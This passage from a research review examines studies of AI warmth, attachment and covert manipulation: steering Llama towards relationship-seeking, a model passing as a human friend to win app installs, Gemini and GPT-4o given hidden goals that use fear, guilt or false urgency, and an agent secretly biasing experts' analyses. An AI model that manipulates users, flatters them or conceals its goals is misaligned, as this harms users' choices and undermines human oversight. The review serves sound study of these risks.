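The multiplier λ sets the dose. To find the vector, the researchers used language models to produce about 16,000 training examples, each with two replies to the same message. One reply was written to build a relationship, for example through humour, simulated emotion or interest in the user's life, and the other to keep the user at a distance. They then trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-building replies more likely and subtracting it made distant replies more likely. The trial used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

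In a separate study, 297 people rated the steered conversations. They rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. The vector's effect also persisted when simulated users asked the model to change its style halfway through a conversation. The steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models steered by instructions moved by about four points.

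Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning that it more readily told users what they wanted to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some participants may have preferred the warmer versions because those versions agreed with them more.

### The month-long trial

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, gender and race. About 400 people at each dose talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout didn't depend on the version they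 talked to.

Another 1,506 people had one conversation, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Together, the two studies had 3,534 participants. People weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between a month of chats and a single chat are weaker evidence than comparisons within either study.

The main analysis compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. All the differences below are in points on 0–100 scales.

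| What participants rated | When | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 |
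| Reliance on the model for advice and problems | Weekly | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | Weekly | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end | +5.8 |

Comfort with sharing was high for every version, averaging 68 out of 100. This rating measures how people feel about disclosure, whereas Gausen's team used games in which models extract secrets to test what people actually reveal.

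### Liking fell while wanting rose

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to continue or repeat it. The two usually occur together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about the same amount.

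Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended, the main measure of wanting, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Participants who had used the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship at the end of the month. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. Meanwhile, participants' sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions.

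The evidence that liking fell is strong, because it rests on more than 37,000 ratings, but the evidence that wanting rose is weaker. Sadness was measured with a single question, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. They may have been sorry it was ending without having wanted it more each week. Sadness also rose among people who used the cold versions. The question about future companionship is better evidence, because the researchers asked it before and after and compared randomly assigned groups, but it measures what people intended, not what they later did.

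At the individual level, end-of-week sadness rose while liking for the model fell in about 23% of participants. The researchers treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and in one extra person for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. The classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so a very small rise in sadness counted as much as a large one.

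The published summary of Gausen's talk describes "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, noting that higher doses usually deepen an addiction, whereas their warmest version put people off. Using a warm version for a month also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, although people who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD).

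*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The Kirk trial had no group doing a different daily activity, so it can show that warmth adds to attachment but not whether people get more attached to a daily chat than to other pastimes.

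### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience become off-putting when they go beyond what people expect from a machine. The study tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

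Because of this peak, a smaller study that compared only a neutral model with a very warm one could miss most of the effect. Ordinary models are already fairly close to the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. Newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking.

### Saying goodbye

People may exaggerate or play down their feelings when they report their own attachment. So at the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

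Overall, 44% stayed to say goodbye. Their sadness score averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, though random assignment doesn't support this comparison.

Participants chose to say goodbye most often at moderate warmth, but also fairly often with the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups didn't differ reliably on average. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have stayed out of politeness or curiosity, or in the hope of finally getting a warmer reply. Whether people say goodbye is a useful check on the sadness ratings, but it would be a poor measure of attachment on its own.

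How long users stay on companion apps reflects pressure from the apps as well as attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major apps responded to users' farewells with tactics such as guilt appeals, which made people stay longer.

### What other long studies add

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) briefly describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which found that emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text or voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent. Researchers therefore need to measure trust at the start, or they may attribute to the conversations a difference that existed before the trial.

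Surveys of existing users can cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. But users chose how much to chat, and people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to the app. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrects statistically for this dropout, but the correction helps only if its assumptions about the missing people are right. The Kirk trial provides much stronger evidence of cause, but it can't show what happens to people who choose a companion and keep it for a year.

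### A request after a week of trust-building

Fraudsters have long used rapport to get compliance. In romance-baiting scams, workers spend weeks befriending a victim by text before senior colleagues steer the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined one operation of about 300 people and found that 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

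To test whether a model could do that work, the researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing delays and small mistakes. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

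About 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. Participants also gave the AI higher overall trust scores and sent it most of their messages. However, ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew and only 22 completed the study, so the percentages correspond to about ten and four people.

Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the exact McNemar test gives about a 3% probability of a gap this large by chance. If none of them did, the probability is about 18%. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four installed both.

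The requests also differed: the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, with different pretexts, and some people may have had more use for a productivity app. The human partners did the job as part of their normal working day, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the experience of real scammers. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) nevertheless repeats the two percentages, without the sample size, as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. The study is better evidence that a model can pass as a human friend for a week, because nearly all the participants who became suspicious decided they were talking to a person after all.

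Even a much larger version wouldn't show that trust caused the compliance, because the two partners differed in many ways besides how much people trusted them, including how much they wrote and what they asked for.

### Testing whether rapport causes compliance

In many studies, people rate their conversation partner after the persuasion attempt. Someone who has just agreed with a chatbot has reason to think it competent and trustworthy, so a warm rating may be a result of being convinced. Generally trusting people may also be more likely both to like the chatbot and to do what it asks.

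An experiment on charitable giving shows how misleading such a correlation can be. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each chatted for three minutes with one of eight chatbots raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. They then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate, and afterwards rated the chatbot. Each extra point of closeness on a seven-point scale was associated with about €1 more in donations. This correlation alone doesn't establish that making a chatbot more likeable would increase donations.

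But the researchers had also randomly assigned people to optimistic or pessimistic chatbots. People trusted the pessimistic ones less but, if anything, donated slightly more after talking to them. Trust could still increase donations. The pessimistic chatbots talked about loss and death while the optimistic ones told success stories, and the bleaker content may have raised donations despite the lower trust.

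*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then gave every participant the same prewritten arguments against the experts, in either a neutral tone or a warm one with greetings, praise and emojis. The study also varied whether the assistant explained the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies. Participants then decided again.

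The warm assistant reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one on a 0–100 scale, but only without the personal references. Warmth had no detectable effect on the decision. In every group, more than half of the participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

This design is close to the one the question needs, but it tests warm wording more than rapport. A few emojis in a twelve-minute survey are very different from a month of daily conversation. Participants noticed the warmth, but it didn't detectably increase their trust, perhaps because they already found the neutral assistant fairly warm. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the decision, and they note that the link between trust and persuasion can't establish a mechanism.

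A better test would build rapport before trying to persuade anyone. Researchers would randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral version of one model and have them talk with it for several sessions about subjects unrelated to the later request. They would then measure rapport to check that the warm version had produced more of it. Finally, everyone would receive the same request and arguments, word for word, and the researchers would count how many people in each group complied. Being persuaded couldn't affect the rapport ratings, which would come before the request, and better arguments couldn't explain a difference in compliance.

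A warm chat may also put people in a better mood, as it did in the Kirk trial, and cheerful people may agree to more requests no matter who makes them. To rule this out, half of each group could receive the request from an unfamiliar partner. If the bond matters, the warm version should increase compliance more when the request comes from the familiar partner than when it comes from the unfamiliar one.

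If roughly half of participants comply, comparing warm and neutral groups would take about 392 people in each to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in compliance, by the formula in the previous section. Adding the unfamiliar partner makes four groups, and detecting a 10-point difference between the two warmth effects would take about 784 people in each, or 3,136 in all.

Kirk and colleagues had fewer people than that in their month-long trial, but they collected some of the relevant data. Every week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with their version of the model, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left those results for a separate paper. The same steered model also held the persuasive conversations, so a warmer version may have argued differently or agreed more readily with the participant. Even if the warm versions raised more money, we couldn't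 tell how much of the increase came from the relationship and how much from what the model said when it asked.

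## Measuring covert manipulation: hidden goals in one conversation and over weeks

Researchers studying covert manipulation can give a model a hidden goal by writing it into the model's instructions. Showing that the model bypassed someone's reasoning is much harder, because a person who changes her mind in a chat may have been tricked or may have heard a good argument.

Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller experiment on shopping and personal problems come closest to testing manipulation itself, because the researchers gave a model a hidden goal and told it to manipulate people towards it. An eight-week field experiment and an Anthropic study of expert analysts also hid the goal, but the models pursued it mostly with ordinary arguments. The UK AI Security Institute's games test a related skill, getting a secret out of someone.

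### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either read one-sided cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had one of two sets of instructions.

Both prompts gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or moving money into the risky fund. The manipulation prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The goal-only prompt left out those instructions and prohibited the model from inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.

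In the finance studies, the card readers saw three cards praising the fund the researchers were promoting and three criticising the other. The researchers presented these cards as analysts' opinions, the policy cards as summaries of search results, and the health cards as reviews from a focus group.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped when someone who disagreed with the model's goal crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale. For everyone else, they counted a belief as strengthened only if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

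Each study also offered participants two actions. The first was a commitment in principle. Participants could sign a petition in the policy studies or ask to consult an adviser in the other two domains. The second involved money. They could donate part of their bonus to a civic group, stake a bonus on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the debriefing, so they believed they were risking or giving up real money.

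The finance action is an imprecise measure of manipulation. Participants staked the bonus on their own final strategy, so the measure would apparently also count someone who ignored the chatbot and confidently backed her own choice. Part of any increase could reflect the confidence people gain from talking a decision through.

The table below gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, and odds ratios comparing each chat group with the card readers. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

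| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only prompt | Manipulation prompt | Odds ratio, goal-only | Odds ratio, manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
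| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
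| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

### More manipulative cues, similar outcomes

The language model that judged Gemini's responses in the policy conversations looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

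The manipulation prompt produced at least one cue in 30.3% of responses, compared with 8.8% for the goal-only prompt. Yet the two prompts had similar effects on people. None of the four policy outcomes differed reliably between them, and across all three domains only three of the twelve outcomes did: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful. That is a fair reading, but the results don't show that the cues had no effect. The manipulation prompt did at least as well as the goal-only prompt on every outcome in the table, and all three reliable differences favoured it. The studies could easily have missed a modest advantage. For belief flips on policy, each group had a little over 500 people, which by the formula given earlier is enough to detect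 a difference of about 9 percentage points, but the observed difference was between 3 and 4 points.

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. The prompts' effects differed reliably only in finance and health, where the difference in cue rates is unknown.

The judge was right on 94.8% of examples that experts had labelled as clearly manipulative or clearly not, but it matched human labels on only 57.3% of a set of borderline responses. People also disagreed about the borderline responses. On a small sample of them, domain experts' agreement with the judge scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with laypeople scored slightly below zero. The same judge rated the responses to both prompts, so the large gap between the results for the two prompts is probably real, but the exact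 percentages depend heavily on how borderline responses are treated.

In a separate test with simulated participants, the researchers added a prompt that only asked the model to help the person decide. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of responses with this prompt, 22.3% with the goal-only prompt and 64.5% with the manipulation prompt. This shows that a hidden goal can lead a model to use manipulative tactics without being told to. But the rates were much higher than with real people, so simulated conversations are unreliable for estimating how often real users would encounter these tactics.

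Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their beliefs when the model had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. People were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was steering them toward when it had appealed to fear or guilt. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, which the researchers issued after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

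The researchers didn't assign the cues at random, so these correlations are weak evidence about cause. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant had already refused to change their mind, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

### How much of the effect was honest persuasion

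With the goal-only prompt, more than 90% of policy responses contained none of the eight cues. Even so, 46% of the people whom the model argued against flipped, compared with 31% of those who read cards. Ordinary arguments could account for much of this difference. Unlike a card, a chatbot can answer a participant's questions, and the researchers suggest that the back-and-forth may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investment task.

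To separate these influences, the studies would have needed another group in which the model openly argued for the same option and used only honest methods. Without that group, the odds ratios measure how well a chatbot with a hidden goal moves people compared with reading one-sided material, but not how much of the movement came from hiding the goal or from manipulation.

### Differences between domains and countries

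The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health by odds ratio, but these ratios also depend on how persuasive the cards were. The finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of the people who already leaned the right way, while the health cards did so for 58%. After a chat with the manipulative version, the share with strengthened beliefs was highest in health (59%), followed by policy (56%) and finance (49%), the reverse of the odds-ratio order. For belief flips, finance ranked first by both odds ratio and share.

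The health chatbot may also have been worse than the finance and policy chatbots. Participants rated the goal-only version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found the health version the most repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety guardrails on health made the chatbot stick closely to the information in its instructions.

Participants in India differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while fewer than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed a reliable difference. In the policy and health studies, for example, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action. These comparisons combined all three conditions, including the people who read cards, so they show that responses to the same tasks differ by country, but not whether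 an AI can manipulate people more easily in some countries than in others.

The researchers also note that the studies covered only text conversations between one person and one model, and caused no real harm. The studies didn't test highly personalised tactics aimed at vulnerable people, or settings such as companionship and romance, where a person may already be attached to the model.

### Steering people towards bad choices

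In the DeepMind studies, either fund could be a sensible choice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave people options designed to be bad for them, so the outcome is a closer proxy for harm.

The researchers wrote financial situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and an equal number of emotional ones, such as dealing with criticism at work. Each of the 233 participants imagined themselves in three of them. Each situation had one best option and three harmful ones. In the financial situations, the harmful options included a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but recurring fees. In the emotional situations, they were withdrawing from the problem, venting and self-blame.

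Participants rated the options, had a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the assistant. The neutral assistant had instructions to give unbiased help. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and its prompt offered 100 points for success, 50 for steering the participant to a different harmful option, and none if the participant chose the best option. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. All three could see the participant's answers to a short personality test.

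| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the first two financial figures, but the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report matches the table's 61.4% and 28.3%, so those are probably correct.

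The manipulative assistants clearly led to worse choices than the neutral one. But the neutral assistant also helped, since more than a quarter of its users' decisions moved to the best option. The gap of 33 percentage points in the financial scenarios therefore combines the harm from manipulation with the benefit of the neutral assistant's advice. To measure the harm alone, the researchers would have needed a group that reconsidered its choices without an assistant.

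Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, because the list of tactics barely changed the results. But even without the list, GPT-4o was told to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions and to consider vulnerabilities linked to their personality. The comparison is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o didn't need the list than that tactics don't matter. The comparison was also imprecise, because each of the six groups had only about 39 people who made three choices each. Even if those choices were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

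Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. The researchers didn't ask whether participants suspected a hidden motive, but some mentioned one in their comments on the financial scenarios. Nobody with the neutral assistant did, compared with 13.2% (about five people) with the manipulative assistant and 28.9% (about eleven) with the version that had the list of tactics. These groups were small, but the list may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

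The choices were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to check the assistant's advice as carefully as they would before spending their own money. On the other hand, the researchers screened out people with physical or mental health conditions that might make the study distressing, and some of those people may be easier to manipulate.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) tested a hidden commercial goal with a real choice. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Participants didn't know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books. Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, but the result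 makes it harder to attribute all such effects to people playing along with an imaginary scenario.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these experiments had people use a chatbot to make a particular decision. In ordinary use, a chatbot with a hidden political goal has to wait for a suitable moment or risk giving itself away. Velez and colleagues studied this situation in an eight-week experiment, where hidden arguments about universal basic income (UBI) had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation (0.034 SD compared with 0.36 SD). They estimate that in a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1.

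The hidden instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", was deliberately mild. It told the assistant to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally. If a classifier flagged a mention in the closing paragraph as forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

The two kinds of persuasion differed in more than secrecy, most obviously in how often UBI came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw a mention. Everyone who had the open conversation discussed it. Velez and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating the effect of hidden persuasion on people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The effect doubled to 0.068 SD, so the tenfold difference became roughly fivefold.

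The comparison also depends on timing, because the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the open conversation, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14 SD. By that estimate, the open conversation was about two and a half times as effective. This comparison is less reliable, because the researchers added it later and people who discussed money or jobs that day may differ from the rest.

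Some of the remaining gap probably exists because the hidden persuasion contained less argument and people paid less attention to it. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a conversation with hidden persuasion, compared with 212 in an open one. Participants in the open conversation were there to discuss UBI, while someone who has asked for help with a budget may skim past a remark about government policy.

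An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't the main reason the hidden UBI arguments had little effect. For about a week, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, while a comparison group got a balanced version. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media, so the subject reliably came up. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of the hidden UBI arguments. The effect was still 0.10 SD three weeks later but was no longer detectable after about nine weeks. The test shows that a hidden instruction can shift opinions when people spend time on the subject, but it can't settle why the UBI arguments had less effect, because it wasn't preregistered and used a different topic.

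The main experiment provides little sign that the effects of repeated exposure add up. The weekly surveys showed no growing effect. The researchers also used participants' earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to bring up UBI. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations over the eight weeks and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third didn't change their minds more. This is a very weak test of repetition, because even the top third had fewer than two short mentions on average. A chatbot that raised a subject every day might have a larger effect, though it would also be easier to notice.

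Even with this mild version, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the main control group to say that the platform seemed biased (0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also slightly less inclined to recommend it or keep using it (both 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues argue that a company could therefore lose users through hidden persuasion. The evidence for that is weak, because the group sent about as many messages as the controls and trusted the platform just as much.

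The comparison also can't show which method would have the larger effect months later. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the hidden persuasion had worked poorly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, only about 15% of the models' initial effect remained after 5 to 10 months. If the effect of the open UBI conversation faded as much, about 0.05 SD would remain, though the effect of the hidden persuasion might fade as well.

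This experiment is a good test of one covert change to a chatbot's instructions, on a subject that comes up fairly often. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion, so a similar instruction about either of those subjects would have applied even less often. The experiment is a weaker guide to what a determined company could do because, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't train the model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources.

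### Honest advice with a hidden lean

An assistant can have much more influence when it gives advice just as someone has to make a decision. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of whether one thing causes another. The specialists analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end its advisory programme for members. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the specialists worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

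The analysis required four choices of method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure the programme's success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its option, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

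On the choices of method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched the coin flip about half the time. The effect was 72 percentage points, since about 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% did when it favoured the alternative. Participants were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken when the agent leaned the other way.

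The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the choice of method. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based on the agent's randomly assigned leans were right for 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%, or about ten fewer people in this small study.

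Participants mostly remembered their choices accurately, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. That doesn't prove they were unaware of its influence, because an analyst convinced by a colleague will often give the colleague's reasons without naming the colleague.

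The influence tested here falls between rational persuasion and manipulation. The agent made sound arguments that participants could check. But Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion also requires transparent goals, and the agent concealed that a coin flip had determined its position. Participants may have taken its advice as a considered judgement about their data.

Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible and arguing over them would have taken time. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The study had no group working with a human colleague who had the same hidden leanings, so it can't show whether people defer more to an AI than to a person. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although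 an effect of 72 points is too large for that to matter much.

Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the finding as a problem for human oversight of AI-assisted work. The worry is reasonable even if each choice was fine, because many analysts using the same agent could make the same debatable choices, and their reports would look like independent expert opinions.

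### Getting secrets out of people

The UK AI Security Institute has also tested whether models can get people to reveal information. Gausen reports that 16,000 people took part in social deduction games, in which players conceal information and try to work out what the others are hiding. The researchers gave participants an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen describes the models as "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but in her talk she gives no success rates and doesn't say which human players the models outperformed.

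One advantage of the games over belief ratings is that they record actions people take against their own interest in the game. But a participant may reveal a secret because she thinks she is talking to a human, in which case the game mainly tests whether the model can pass as a person. If she suspects her partner is an AI but reveals the secret because the model gives her a good reason to, that is closer to manipulation. Researchers could separate these cases by telling some participants that their partner is an AI and checking how many still reveal the secret.

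Players of such a game also expect to be deceived, unlike someone asking a chatbot which fund to choose, and a model can win without changing anyone's opinion. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model could steer voters or investors. Such a score is more relevant to fraud and espionage, where an attacker may only need to obtain a password or a name.

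## Measuring falsehood construction: whether people come to believe false claims

To measure falsehood construction, researchers have to know what the model claimed, whether it was true, and what the person believed afterwards. A player who reveals a password may not have come to believe anything false, so that outcome alone isn't enough. The largest body of evidence comes from four experiments in which models argued for and against conspiracy theories. Other researchers have used quizzes and news headlines, where the right answer is easier to establish.

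### What researchers need to record

If an investment chatbot invents ten years of high returns and a customer buys the fund, several things had to happen before the purchase. Researchers who record only the purchase can't distinguish them.

A model's score falls if it refuses to mislead people. A model that complies can still say mostly true things, so researchers check its claims one by one, usually with software that extracts them from the transcript and looks them up online. Checking claims individually doesn't show how well they fit together. Invented figures may convince nobody if they contradict each other, and a model can also use only accurate figures to support a false conclusion.

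Researchers can compare how strongly a person believes a false claim before and after the conversation to see whether the model persuaded them. They can then correct the claim and ask for another rating to see whether the false belief lasts.

Deciding what counts as false can also be difficult. Jones and Bergen note that many claims have gained or lost acceptance over time, and that people still dispute others. Most experiments avoid the problem by using trivia or theories with very little evidence.

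### Comparing honest and false arguments

If a model moves people 14 points towards a false answer, it may be especially good at deceiving people, or it may just argue well for any answer. To find out which, researchers can have the same model argue for the true answer and compare the two shifts.

Take the question of whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The answer is Mexico. Imagine three groups of 100 people who rate their belief in that answer on a 0–100 scale, and suppose each group starts at an average of 60. One group talks with a model that argues for Mexico and ends at 78. Another talks with a model that argues for Italy and ends at 48. A control group chats about something else and ends at 62, perhaps because some people gave the question more thought. The shifts, after allowing for the control group, are:

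honest brief: (78 − 60) − (62 − 60) = 16 points towards the truth

false brief: (60 − 48) + (62 − 60) = 14 points towards the falsehood

difference: 16 − 14 = 2 points in favour of the truth

This model moves people about 15 points toward whichever side it argues for, and only slightly more when that side is true. A model that moved people 16 points toward true claims and 2 points toward false ones would be just as persuasive when arguing for the truth, but poor at convincing people of falsehoods.

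The control group matters more here than in an ordinary persuasion study, because any drift in ratings adds to one shift and subtracts from the other, which changes the difference between them by twice the drift. Without the control group, the shifts would be 18 and 12, and the advantage for the truth would look like 6 points instead of 2. The difference is also hard to measure precisely. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 after adjustment for starting belief, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the 2-point estimate.

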